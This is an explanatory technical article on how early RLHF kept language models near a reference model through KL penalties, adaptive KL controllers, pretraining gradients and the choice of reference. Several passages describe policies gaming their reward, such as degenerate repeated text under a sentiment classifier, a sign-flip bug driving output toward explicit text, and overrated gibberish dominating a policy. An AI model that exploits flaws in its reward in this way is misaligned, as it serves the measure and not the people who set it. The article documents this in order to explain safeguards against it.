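# How early RLHF kept language models close to their starting point: KL controllers, pretraining gradients and reference resets, 2019–2022 and after

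## What the anchor is and how it enters the training objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce text that people rate highly. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far, and it writes by sampling one token after another. It acquires these probabilities in pretraining, by learning to predict the next token across a very large body of text, most of it written by people. A pretrained model therefore imitates the text it was trained on. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, depending on what tends to follow such text on the web. RLHF shifts the model's probabilities toward responses that human judges prefer.

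Starting with OpenAI's first experiments in 2019, designers of RLHF systems added an anchor, a part of the training objective or procedure that keeps the model close to an earlier model or to human-written data. The usual anchor is a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes this penalty as the most popular tool of its kind in RLHF as of 2026.

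### The pipeline

The best-known early pipeline produced InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its three steps. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trained GPT-3 to imitate example responses written by contractors, using about 13,000 prompts. For the second, labelers ranked four to nine model responses to each of another 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The last step was reinforcement learning to increase that number, on 31,000 prompts without human labels.

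The reward model learns from pairs of responses. If labelers preferred y₁ to y₂, the training loss for the pair is −log σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference between two scores therefore represents the log odds that a labeler prefers one response to the other. A difference of 1 corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance.

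In the reinforcement learning step, the model being trained is called the policy. It generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy so that responses with better-than-expected scores become more likely. PPO limits how far one update can move the policy from the version that generated the responses, but this limit resets with every batch, so small changes add up. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used two million responses in its experiments, or roughly two thousand batches for the style tasks and four thousand for summarization. Tracking the policy's total distance from its starting point requires a separate term in the training objective.

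Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations is optional. Ziegler and colleagues had no labeler-written examples. They started from GPT-2, asked labelers to pick the best of four samples, and in their main summarization runs applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model.

### Measuring the drift

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the policy gives to response y after prompt x, and let ρ(y|x) be the probability under the reference model, a frozen earlier model from which the designers count drift. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference is

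KL(π‖ρ) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)].

KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, averaged over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. At 1 nat, the policy's responses are typically about 2.7 times as probable under the policy as under the reference, and at 10 nats they are about 22,000 times as probable.

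Nobody can carry out this sum for a language model. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so even the 24-token continuations in the 2019 style experiments come in about 10^113 versions. Without a cap on length the sum has infinitely many terms, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out. Trainers estimate it from samples instead. The policy writes a response, both models compute the log-probability of each token in it, and the differences add up to an estimate:

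log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] = Σ_t [log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log ρ(y_t | x, y_<t)].

The estimate is correct on average but unreliable for any single response, and it can be negative even though true KL cannot. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, gives the example of two normal distributions whose means are a tenth of a standard deviation apart. The true KL is 0.005 nats, and single-sample estimates have a standard deviation twenty times as large. Adding the term ρ/π − 1, which averages to zero, makes every estimate non-negative and reduces the standard deviation to 1.42 times the true KL. Amini and colleagues instead compute the exact KL between the two next-token distributions at each position in a sampled response, and prove that the resulting estimate never has higher variance than the plain one.

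Early RLHF subtracted the plain log ratio from the reward, which turns out to have been a sound choice. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared four arrangements, putting either the plain log ratio or Schulman's version into either the reward or the loss. When a policy trains on fresh samples of its own, only the plain log ratio in the reward gives a gradient that is correct on average. A change in the policy alters KL in two ways, by changing which responses the policy writes and by changing the log ratio of each given response. The second effect averages to exactly zero because probabilities must sum to one, so the gradient is still correct on average when the log ratio is treated as a fixed part of the reward. If the plain log ratio is put directly into the loss, only the second effect remains, and the gradient averages to zero. In the paper's tests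 on mathematics problems with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the early arrangement trained stably, while the plain log ratio in the loss led to instability and Schulman's version in the reward led to collapse.

### The penalized reward and its optimum

Ziegler and colleagues trained the policy on this modified reward:

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β · log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)].

The KL coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per nat of drift from the reference. Averaged over the policy's responses, the penalty equals β times the KL, but an individual response earns a small bonus if it is less likely under the policy than under the reference. Since the log ratio is a sum over tokens, trainers can apply the penalty to each token, as Ouyang and colleagues did, even though the reward model scores only the finished response.

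The strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward depends on the scale of r as well as on β, so the same β can have different effects in two papers. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward to have a variance of 1 on samples from the reference, so their β gives the penalty per unit of KL in standard deviations of reward. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero, but they don't describe rescaling it.

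The policy that maximizes the average of R has a closed form:

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute this π* into the objective. The average of R under any policy π then equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). The first part does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, calls the result a "reward-tilted reference", which describes it well: take the reference, multiply each response's probability by exp(r/β), and renormalize. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as a prior updated on evidence.

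Suppose a prompt has just three possible responses. The reference model usually gives a dull one, sometimes a decent one and rarely an excellent one.

| | Reference | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull response | 0.70 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Decent response | 0.25 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Excellent response | 0.05 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| Average reward | 0.40 | | 1.55 | 2.74 |
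| KL from the reference (nats) | 0 | | 0.68 | 2.37 |

At β = 1 the multipliers are e⁰, e¹ and e³, which turn the reference probabilities into weights of 0.70, 0.68 and 1.00. Dividing these by their sum, 2.38, gives the optimal probabilities. Every response then has the same penalized reward, about 0.87. The penalty subtracts 2.13 from the excellent response's reward of 3 because that response became more likely, and adds 0.87 to the dull response's reward of 0 because that one became less likely. No other policy has a higher average penalized reward. A policy that always gave the excellent response would have a reward of 3 and a penalty of log 20, which is almost exactly 3, so it would score about zero, worse than the untouched reference at 0.40. Halving β weakens the penalty enough that the excellent response gets nearly nine tenths of the probability.

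Because the reference probability is multiplied, a response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. The optimum can therefore only reweight what the reference already produces. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, observe that a later algorithm with a target of this form can likewise preserve or reweight the modes of a frozen reference but cannot add any.

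Real language models give almost every string some tiny probability, so in practice this limit penalizes unlikely responses rather than ruling them out. To produce a response every time when the reference model gives it a one-in-a-million chance, a policy must drift 13.8 nats. At β = 1, that is worthwhile only if the response beats the alternatives by about 14 units of reward; at β = 0.1, a margin of 1.4 is enough. If the reward model overrates some strange text by more than that, the optimal policy will produce it.

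Training does not necessarily reach the optimum that the formula gives. Ziegler and colleagues checked this on a task with a known reward, the positive sentiment of a continuation. They estimated the best achievable reward at each level of KL by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β), as in the formula. After two million continuations, the length of their main runs, PPO was still well short of this estimate, and longer training closed most of the gap. The early policies may therefore have stopped some way short of the optimum.

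### The two directions of KL

KL is not symmetric, and its two directions penalize different faults. The penalty uses KL(π‖ρ), which machine learning researchers call reverse KL and which averages over text that the policy generates. Forward KL, KL(ρ‖π), averages over text from the reference, or from human data used in its place.

If a policy drops the excellent response from the earlier three and keeps the other two in their old proportions, reverse KL is only 0.05 nats. Forward KL is infinite, because the policy can no longer produce something that the reference does produce. If a policy instead puts 5% of its probability on a fourth response that the reference would never give, reverse KL is infinite and forward KL is 0.05 nats. The usual RLHF penalty is reverse KL, so it heavily penalizes text that the reference would not have written, but only lightly penalizes the loss of things the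 reference occasionally wrote.

Supervised training minimizes the forward KL, KL(ρ‖π), where ρ is the data distribution and π is the policy. Lambert shows that this KL equals a constant minus the average log-probability the policy gives to the data, so raising the likelihood of human text lowers it. The pretraining gradients that OpenAI mixed into InstructGPT's training are a forward-KL anchor.

A forward anchor preserves only the behaviors in its data. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove this for a simple model that mixes two bell-shaped distributions, one for an old behavior and one for a new one. Training on new data alone drives the old behavior's share to zero, even if the model represents that behavior perfectly, because any probability kept for it lowers the likelihood of the new examples. If a fraction λ of the training data shows the old behavior, its share ends at λ. Real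 networks are far more complex, but the mechanism does not depend on the two-distribution setup.

The KL penalty has a similar limitation, because trainers measure KL on the prompts used in the reinforcement learning step. If none of those prompts involve translation, the policy's translations can change a great deal without adding to the measured KL.

### Where the penalty came from

The penalty predates RLHF for language models and comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes reward but is penalized for deviating from a prior policy. In earlier work, the prior was often the agent's policy from the previous iteration or a uniform distribution. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) instead used a pretrained sequence model as the prior in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a small network on melodies from 30,000 songs, froze a copy, and trained a second copy to follow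 rules of music theory while maximizing E[r]/c − KL. Dividing the reward by c has the same effect as multiplying the KL by c, so c plays the same role as β in later work.

In the original network's melodies, 63% of notes fell in excessively repeated stretches, but after training almost none did. Listeners rated the new melodies significantly higher. A comparison model trained with only the music rules and no prior drifted until its notes were essentially random by the frozen network's standard.

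In a second experiment, on molecules written as strings of characters, the model could exploit the reward by writing very simple strings, such as long chains of carbon, so the team added penalties by hand. Even then, the trained model tended to produce simplistic, carbon-heavy molecules, and its average score for drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. The KL term penalizes strings that are improbable under the pretrained network, but carbon was already highly probable, so the term did little to oppose it. An anchor of this kind gives little protection against bad text that is already probable under the reference model.

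Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied the method to chatbots and to signals from people. The reward combined signs that users were enjoying a conversation, such as positive sentiment and longer replies, with a bonus for asking questions. The paper explains that the log ρ part of the log ratio rewards realistic text and the −log π part rewards variety, which matters because dialog models tend to collapse into a few stock replies. Without the penalty, a standard algorithm learned to ask a question in every turn and to fill every reply to its maximum length with phrases such as "where did you say to me?". With the penalty, the bots wrote plausible sentences that tended to be polite and cheerful. Human raters gave the three versions with KL control total scores of 14.0 to 14.7, against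 10.6 to 11.9 for three methods without it. The gain over the pretrained model was smaller. The trained bots drew more positive reactions from users but no better ratings for quality, which the paper attributes to the crude rewards.

Ziegler and colleagues write that they follow these two papers in using a KL constraint, but their reward came from a model trained on explicit human comparisons.

### The choices that the formula leaves open

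Designers who use the expression ρ · exp(r/β) have to choose both ρ and β. The reference model ρ can be a raw pretrained model, a model already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, or a model from a later stage of training. This choice determines how the policy behaves by default and how heavily each departure from that behavior is penalized. The coefficient β can be a constant, or a controller can adjust it during training, as in some of the 2019 runs. Lambert reports that several 2026 recipes for training agents set β to zero. Because the penalty is computed only on text the policy generates from the training prompts, designers may add other data to protect abilities that those prompts don't exercise.

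The remaining decision is when to change the reference ρ. RLHF often runs in rounds, each with new comparisons and a new reward model, and a team can start a round by making the latest policy the new reference. In the three-response example, suppose the optimum at β = 1 becomes the new reference and training is repeated with the same rewards and the same β. The exponents add, so the result is exactly the optimum at β = 0.5 for the original reference, which gives the excellent response a probability of 0.89. The policy is then only 0.49 nats from the new reference but 2.37 nats from the original model.

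## The adaptive KL controller of 2019

For a given reward and β, the penalized objective has exactly one optimal policy, and that policy has one value of KL. However, Ziegler and colleagues found that training runs with the same β and different random seeds (the numbers that determine a run's random choices) sometimes ended at quite different values of KL. Their runs stopped before reaching the optimum, which probably explains part of the spread, because the final KL then depended on how far each run had got.

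The spread in KL made experiments hard to compare. A policy that drifts further usually earns more reward, so if one run ends at a KL of 5 nats and another at 12, the second can score higher even if its training method is no better. For some experiments the team therefore chose a target KL in advance and let β vary. After each batch, a feedback rule called the adaptive KL controller compared the policy's KL with the target and adjusted β to bring the two together.

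The main experiments that used the controller were about style. The policy received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a collection of books and generated a 24-token continuation. Labelers saw four continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" one or, in a second task, the most "vividly descriptive" one. The team wanted to know how many of these labels a reward model needs, and whether labelers should keep rating the policy's new output during training, so they had to compare separate runs.

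### The rule

The controller has two lines:

e = clip((KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2)

β ← β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

The first line computes how far the KL is from the target, as a fraction of the target, and clips the result to ±20%. The second multiplies β by one plus a tenth of the clipped value, so β never changes by more than 2% in one update.

If the target is 6 nats and the policy's KL is 12, the error is 100%, the clip reduces it to 20%, and β rises by 2%. If the KL stays that high, β doubles after about 35 updates and grows tenfold after about 116. A style run had roughly 1,950 updates, so the controller had time to correct even a very poor initial β. Between 4.8 and 7.2 nats, the clip has no effect and the correction is proportional to the error. At 6.6 nats, β rises by 1%.

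Ziegler and colleagues call this a "log-space proportional controller" because each correction is proportional to the error, and multiplying β by a factor adds to its logarithm. Each correction is applied to the previous β, so corrections accumulate, and β stops changing only when the KL is at the target. A rule that computed β afresh from the current error would usually settle away from the target, because only a lasting error would keep β away from its default value.

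Instead of using the gain of 0.1 directly, OpenAI's released code multiplies the clipped error by n_steps/horizon, with a horizon of 10,000, as Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) explains. If n_steps is the number of continuations in a batch, 1,024, the ratio is 0.102, close to the paper's 0.1. The speed of adjustment then depends on how many continuations the policy has written rather than how many updates it has had. The code starts β at 0.15 and sets a target of 6 nats for both style tasks, although the paper gives 10 for sentiment.

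Limiting changes in β to 2% per update keeps one unusual batch from upsetting the penalty, but it also makes the controller slow. It can bring a policy back over several updates, but it cannot stop a sudden jump. Hugging Face ran into this problem when it tried to reproduce the 2019 results. The neural-network libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow implement the Adam optimizer slightly differently, and PyTorch's version made larger changes early in training. In a test on the first two epochs, it moved the policy about six times as far in approximate KL as TensorFlow's version did. With a larger GPT-2 model, the KL in one sentiment run then climbed to 17.5 nats against a target of 6.

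The idea of adjusting β was older. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, traces it to a variant of PPO from 2017 that doubled or halved β around a target KL. A single update of that rule could thus make a change that takes the 2019 controller 35 updates. The two rules also controlled different quantities. PPO's penalty applied to the KL between the policy before and after an update, so its target limited the size of each step. The 2019 target applies to the total distance from the reference model. (Hugging Face's description mentions the KL from "the previous policy", which fits PPO's rule better than this one.)

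The slower rule suits the total distance from the starting model because accumulated drift takes many updates to reverse, whereas the size of a single step responds to β at once. If the KL took ten updates to start falling, a rule that doubled β at each update would have raised β about a thousandfold by then, and the penalty would pull the policy back far past the target. A rule that raised β by 2% per update would have increased it by 22%.

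### What a target of 6 or 10 nats allows

Ziegler and colleagues set the KL target at 6 nats for descriptiveness and 10 for sentiment, or 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token over 24 tokens. At these targets, a typical token in the policy's output is about 1.3 times as probable under the policy as under the reference for descriptiveness, and 1.5 times for sentiment.

These small ratios multiply over the whole continuation. If a policy samples from the reference and discards everything outside some preferred set, its KL is the logarithm of one over the share of reference samples that fall in the set. With 6 nats, such a policy can write only a kind of text that the reference produces once in 400 continuations, and with 10 nats, one that it produces once in 22,000.

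When the reward models were trained on 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred the tuned policy's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. For sentiment, they also preferred the policy trained on human comparisons to one trained on scores from an automatic sentiment classifier 77% of the time.

The samples show how the sentiment policy differed from the original model at a KL of 10 nats. In one excerpt, three characters walk up to a constable in a police station. The original model continues with ordinary dialogue, while somebody smiles in all three of the tuned policy's continuations that the paper prints. The text is still fluent and coherent, but a narrower range of things happens in it. The direction of KL used in the penalty permits this, since it penalizes the policy only slightly for dropping continuations that the reference sometimes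 wrote.

Quadrupling the number of comparisons to 20,000 made almost no difference. Labelers preferred the 5,000-comparison policy 48% of the time for sentiment and 47% for descriptiveness. Collecting labels during training did not help either, with splits of 50% and 48%. These policies had the same KL target, so a difference in drift probably does not explain the near ties. But the controller did not remove all the variation between seeds, and the paper omits error bars because the team had no estimate of the largest source of variance, randomness across training runs.

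### Training without the penalty

To study the method with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the labelers with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. The reward was the classifier's log odds that a text was positive. Without the KL penalty, the policy reached an average score of about +8, equivalent to a 99.97% probability that a text was positive. The policy produced the same string of words for quite different excerpts, including "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

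Keeping the policy's output varied did not prevent the collapse. The team tried an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many continuations. They aimed for an entropy of 30 nats, or 1.25 per token, which is as much variety as choosing evenly among three or four tokens at every step. The continuations varied but were still nonsense, with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly tightly", and the average score was again about +8.

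An entropy bonus encourages varied text, as the KL penalty does, but unlike the penalty it does not encourage realistic text. A policy can earn the bonus by producing many different kinds of gibberish. In this experiment, the classifier scored only sentiment, so the reference model's probabilities were the only part of the objective that favored coherent English.

The team also plotted reward against KL for a smaller model. Policies further from the reference earned more reward but wrote less natural text. The team estimated the optimal reward at each KL by reweighting samples from the reference, which was practical only at lower KL. At 10 nats, the continuations that the optimal policy favors may appear only once in tens of thousands of samples, so the estimate requires too many samples. The gap between the trained policies and the optimum is therefore unknown at higher KL, though the policies'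 rewards kept rising there.

A curve of this kind does not show which KL target is right. The classifier's score was the true reward by definition, so it never fell as the text got worse, and someone had to read the samples to judge how much drift was too much.

A bug introduced while the team was reorganizing its code separated the effect of the penalty from that of the reward. The bug flipped the sign of the reward, so training favored the text that labelers rated lowest. According to Ziegler and colleagues, this alone would normally have led to gibberish, but the bug also reversed the KL penalty, and the model kept writing natural language.

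The two sign flips could leave the policy writing natural language if the first one applied to the whole penalized reward, r − β log(π/ρ). Negating that gives −r + β log(π/ρ), which rewards the policy for moving away from the reference model and ought to drive it away from natural language. A second flip, in the penalty alone, gives −r − β log(π/ρ), which penalizes drift again. The optimal policy is then proportional to ρ · exp(−r/β), which is the reference model reweighted toward the worst-rated text.

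OpenAI had instructed labelers on the sentiment task to treat sexually explicit content as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. The policy therefore learned to write only explicit text, even when the excerpt was innocent. The team was asleep during training and discovered the problem only afterward. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output" and suggests that labelers should have had a way to stop the run.

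Both terms of the objective worked as expected from the formula. The penalty kept the text fluent, and the reward determined its subject. Keeping the output close to human writing did not rule out explicit text, because people write plenty of it.

### Fixing the distance or fixing the price

A constant β and a KL target lead to the same policy if β has the right value, but they differ in what stays fixed when the reward changes. In the words of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), β "prices movement away from the reference distribution". With a constant β, the optimal policy moves away from the reference until one more nat of KL would add exactly β units of reward, so the distance depends on how much reward there is to gain.

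The controller sets a target KL divergence from the reference model and adjusts the penalty coefficient β to reach it. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the penalty as a relaxation of a constrained problem, which is to maximize reward while staying inside a region around the reference. In that problem β is a Lagrange multiplier, the weight that places the optimum of the penalized objective on the region's boundary. The controller searches for this value by trial and error.

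Because the controller adjusts β to hit a target KL, the scale of the reward doesn't affect the final policy. If a new reward model gives the same responses scores twice as large, a constant β makes the KL penalty half as strong relative to the reward, while the controller settles at twice the β and produces the same policy.

The difference matters most when the reward model has a flaw that the policy can exploit. In the earlier example with a dull, a decent and an excellent response, β = 1 gave a KL of 0.68 nats. If we add a string of gibberish that the reference would write once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a score of 20, the optimal policies are as follows.

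| | Before the flaw | With the flaw, constant β = 1 | With the flaw, target of 0.68 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 1 | 1 | 1.77 |
| KL from the reference (nats) | 0.68 | 13.7 | 0.68 |
| Share of gibberish | 0 | 99.5% | 5% |
| Share of excellent responses | 42% | 0.2% | 18% |

With a constant β, the reward for gibberish outweighs the KL penalty, and the policy writes almost nothing else. With a KL target, the controller raises β until the policy is back at 0.68 nats, which holds the gibberish to about one response in twenty. The gibberish still accounts for about 0.59 of the 0.68 nats, which leaves little for making excellent responses more common. This happens because the controller limits only the average KL, and a few responses that are extremely unlikely under the reference can use up most of it.

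A KL target limits drift, but it has its own weakness. In practice the policy drifts all the way to the target, even when the reward model can barely tell responses apart. Suppose all the scores in the original example were a tenth as large for that reason. At a constant β of 1, the policy would stay within 0.003 nats of the reference. A controller would lower β to 0.1 and let the policy drift the full 0.68 nats, even if the small differences in score were mostly noise.

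A KL target protects better against a few badly overrated responses, while a constant β protects better against a weak reward, so neither method is safer in general. If β keeps climbing during a controlled run, further drift would greatly increase the reward model's scores.

Ziegler and colleagues used both approaches in the same paper. For summarization, where the policy learned mostly to copy sentences from the source, they kept β constant at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts, and did not fix the final KL divergence. Because they had rescaled the reward to a variance of 1 on reference samples, the penalty reached one standard deviation of reward at 10 nats for the articles and about 33 nats for the posts.

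### Copies, removal and later variants

The controller spread through open-source software in nearly its original form. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController*, part of a reinforcement learning library, cites the section of the 2019 paper that contains the formula. OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.kl_controller* also clips at 20% and divides by a horizon, and it includes a second controller that keeps β constant.

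The second library's documentation defines n_steps as the number of training steps taken. If a user followed this literally and passed 1 after each update, with the old horizon of 10,000, the controller would change β by at most 0.002% per update. Doubling β would take about 35,000 updates, so for most runs the adaptive controller would behave like the constant one.

TRL, Hugging Face's widely used library for training language models with reinforcement learning, also had a copy of the controller. Lambert reports that version 0.11.4 still contained it and that a later rewrite deleted it. Open-instruct, another public codebase, uses a constant β of 0.05 and applies it directly in the loss. Lambert describes the trend as a return to small constant values or to no KL term. One reason is that many newer systems learn from rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a mathematical answer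 is correct, and these are much harder to exploit than a reward model.

Researchers nevertheless continue to adjust β during training, and several recent rules resemble the old ones. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) trains small Llama models on scientific argumentation with GRPO, an algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt. Its rule multiplies β by 1.5 if the KL is more than 20% above a target of 0.03 and divides it by 1.5 if the KL is more than 20% below. These steps resemble PPO's doubling and halving in size. The 2019 rule also has a boundary at 20%, but it makes small corrections when the KL is within 20% of the target, while the newer rule leaves β unchanged.

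This newer rule also keeps β between 0.02 and 0.15. It can raise β from the lower limit to the upper one in five steps, after which the controller can't strengthen the KL penalty any further. The controller can therefore hold the KL steady only while the β needed to do so is within these limits. If the policy found a sufficiently rewarding exploit, the result would be the same as with a constant β of 0.15.

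*Pixelis* (2026), a paper on visual reasoning, uses a PID controller, a standard engineering design. It responds to the current error, the sum of past errors and the latest change in the error. The controller aims to keep the KL between 0.10 and 0.20 nats per token, with a target of 0.15, below the 0.25 and 0.42 of the 2019 style tasks. *Pixelis* states that it settles faster than a purely proportional rule and overshoots less when the data change. Because the controller responds to the latest change, β can start rising while the KL is still below the target but climbing quickly, which addresses the main difficulty with accumulated drift.

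Other work applies the idea to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on human comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO derives its loss from the closed form ρ · exp(r/β)/Z, so it still has a reference model and a β. *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* (Chai, 2026) adjusts β in two ways. A slow adjustment multiplies β by exp(0.01 · (KL − target)/target), which is close to the 2019 rule with a tenth of the gain. A fast one temporarily raises β on batches where the model is uncertain.

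| | Target KL | Change in β per update at twice the target | Limits on β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 6 or 10 nats per continuation | +2% | none stated |
| *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* | 0.03 | +50% | 0.02 to 0.15 |
| *Pixelis* | 0.15 nats per token | about +5%, more if the error persists | 0.001 to 100 |
| Chai, slow adjustment | 0.04 | +1% | 0.05 to 2 |

Two AI judges preferred the responses of Chai's adaptive model to those of a model with a constant β in 86% of comparisons. The experiment was small, with about 300 training pairs, 120 steps and one random seed, and it had no human raters. The constant β was 0.2, the best but also the largest of three values tested, so a larger constant might have done better. On a set of safety prompts, the judges preferred the adaptive model to the untrained one only 30.5% of the time, although it did better than the other DPO models.

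The effect of β is also harder to interpret in DPO. Chai warns that a high β amplifies updates and causes drift, yet the slow adjustment raises β to correct the policy when it has drifted too far. A larger β can do either, because it strengthens the gradient while the model is still undecided between two responses but makes the gradient fade sooner once the model has learned to prefer one. In a short run the first effect may dominate, and raising β could then increase the drift.

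Lee and colleagues use no KL target and set β separately for each pair of responses. They estimate how clearly the model would separate the preferred response from the rejected one if β were slightly smaller or slightly larger. If the separation improves steadily as β falls, the pair gets the smaller value. If it improves steadily as β rises, the pair gets the larger value. The average β over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step. The method outperformed most other DPO variants on general chatbot benchmarks, which suggests that a single β for all examples is not the best choice, at least for DPO.

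*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) transfers what one model learned in reinforcement learning to another. It uses the log ratio between the first model's probabilities after and before that training as a reward. The main problem is the scale of this reward. By the closed form, the log ratio equals the reward the first model was trained on divided by that model's β, plus a constant. Neither that original reward nor β can be recovered from the two models, so nobody can calculate a suitable KL coefficient for the second model in advance. The method adjusts the coefficient according to whether the average reward in a batch is positive or negative, though a KL target would be another solution.

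*Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) observes that the usual objective offers no principled way to choose β, so practitioners typically use rules of thumb or try several values. It proposes learning the β that gives the most reward per unit of statistical distinguishability from the reference. With a KL target, somebody still has to choose the target, and the 2019 paper does not derive its values of 6 and 10 nats. Maximizing a ratio removes that choice, although the result still depends on how far one can trust the reward.

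A more fundamental objection to any KL target is that distance from the reference may be a poor measure of damage. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) has the reference model make minimal corrections to the policy's output, so the constraint tightens when the text degrades and loosens when it improves. On dialogue and code generation, the trained policies earned substantially higher rewards and remained stable despite moving far from the reference. A controller with a fixed target would have pulled them back. Their stability shows that a large KL doesn't have to produce the gibberish seen in 2019. The higher rewards are weaker evidence that the responses improved, because a policy can also score well by exploiting its reward model.

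## Which model served as the reference

The optimal policy only reweights the outputs the reference model can already produce, so its behavior depends on whose writing the reference was trained to imitate. In the main pipelines of 2019 to 2022, the policy also began training as a copy of the reference.

### GPT-2 at a lower temperature

Ziegler and colleagues started from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had pretrained on text from the web. For the two style tasks, they trained it further on BookCorpus, which also supplied the excerpts, so the reference model continued passages in the style of those books. For summarization, they skipped this step and added "TL;DR:" to the end of each article or Reddit post. On the web, a short summary tends to follow this abbreviation of "too long; didn't read", so GPT-2 could attempt one without further training, though the results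 were often inaccurate.

Ziegler and colleagues also built a temperature into the initial model before reinforcement learning began, whereas most users apply one only when they sample from a finished model. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. Dividing the logits by a temperature T below 1 is equivalent to raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling, which shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. They used T = 0.7 for the style tasks and Reddit posts and T = 0.5 for news articles, saying that this gave better samples.

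Suppose GPT-2 considers only four next tokens, with the probabilities in the first column below.

| | Original GPT-2 | T = 0.7 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest token | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Second token | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Third token | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Rarest token | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.007 |
| KL if the policy always picks the likeliest (nats) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| KL if the policy always picks the rarest (nats) | 3.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 |

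Lowering the reference model's temperature increases the KL penalty for an unusual word and reduces it for the most predictable one. The penalty then keeps the policy close to a version of human writing that is more predictable than the text GPT-2 was trained on.

The penalty excludes the change caused by sharpening, so measured KL is zero at the start of training even though the policy already differs from the original GPT-2. In the example, the distribution at T = 0.5 is about 0.1 nats from the original for a single token. If every token were like this one, a summary of the maximum length, 75 tokens, would start about 7 nats from GPT-2 with no penalty.

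### Models trained on human examples

In its next summarization project, OpenAI replaced this general model of web text with a reference model trained to imitate human-written summaries. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, fine-tuned models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Filtering for quality and for summaries of 24 to 48 tokens left about 123,000 posts, and 5% of these were held back for validation. The fine-tuned model generated some of the first summaries that labelers compared, and both the reward model and the policy were initialized from it. It remained the reference for the KL penalty.

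The team knew that training such a model to maximize the likelihood of human text does not distinguish an invented fact from a poor choice of synonym, and teaches it to reproduce bad summaries along with good ones. Labelers preferred a large supervised model's summaries to those written by Reddit users only 43% of the time, but they preferred the summaries of a policy a tenth of that size, trained with human feedback, 61% of the time. Some of the gain from feedback came from longer summaries, but when the team controlled for length, labelers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the Reddit users' about 65% of the time.

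The penalty thus kept the policy close to the writers it was outperforming. The policy could stay close and still do better because the reward made the reference's occasional very good summaries more common. The results don't isolate the effect of the new reference, since Stiennon and colleagues also used larger models than in 2019 and trained and monitored their labelers much more closely.

InstructGPT extended the approach from summaries to general instructions. Its reference model was trained to imitate answers written by contractors, from a team of about 40 that OpenAI had chosen with a screening test. In a survey that 19 of them answered, 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American, and about three quarters were under 35.

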